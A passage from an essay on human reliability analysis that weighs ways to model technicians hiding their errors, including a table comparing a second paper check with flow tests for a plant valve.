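Some people would leave deliberate acts to security staff rather than include them in human reliability analysis, which works reasonably well for sabotage. Security staff have tools that reliability analysts lack, such as access controls and background checks, and a made-up probability can give false confidence. But this division works badly for the frightened technician, who intends no harm and whom a search for malicious insiders would probably miss. Leaving her out also amounts to estimating h as zero, which Brown and Cox's argument doesn't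 support. They wanted analysts to model what attackers might know and do, and to choose defences that hold up over a range of probabilities.

Another reason to leave concealment out is that including it seems to accuse honest people. Arms control officials have made the same complaint about analysts who assume that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus answers that analysts must work out what would happen if someone cheated in order to show that inspection makes honesty the best choice.

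A stricter policy would give no credit to any check that relies on the account of the person or agent being checked. Bell and Swain already do this when a supervisor merely confirms a signature. The rule is easy to apply, needs no estimate of h, and stops plants from improving their numbers by adding signatures. But it discards useful information, because a checker with a list catches most honest errors even when he would miss a disguised one. A plant that gets no credit for such checks may also stop doing them. Like complete dependence, the rule leaves the credit for self-correction in place, so the estimate can still be too low.

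The remaining option is to add concealment to the event tree as a separate branch and give it a range of values. With h from zero to a quarter and the other values as before, the valve estimate runs from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500. The upper end is a judgment, because none of the surveys supplies a value for h. Even a range this wide can still settle a practical choice. Suppose the plant already has one paper check and can make one addition. The figures are the fraction of errors that remain uncaught.

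| Addition to the paper check | Nobody hides errors | A quarter of noticed errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Second paper check | 0.002 | 0.164 |
| Flow test that misses half of the errors | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Flow test that misses one error in ten | 0.002 | 0.020 |

The good flow test is at least as effective as a second paper check at both ends of the range for h, the share of noticed errors that people hide, so the analyst can recommend it without knowing h. The poor flow test is better than the paper check only if h is above about one in 36. To choose between those two, the analyst only has to judge whether h is above that figure, which is easier than estimating h.
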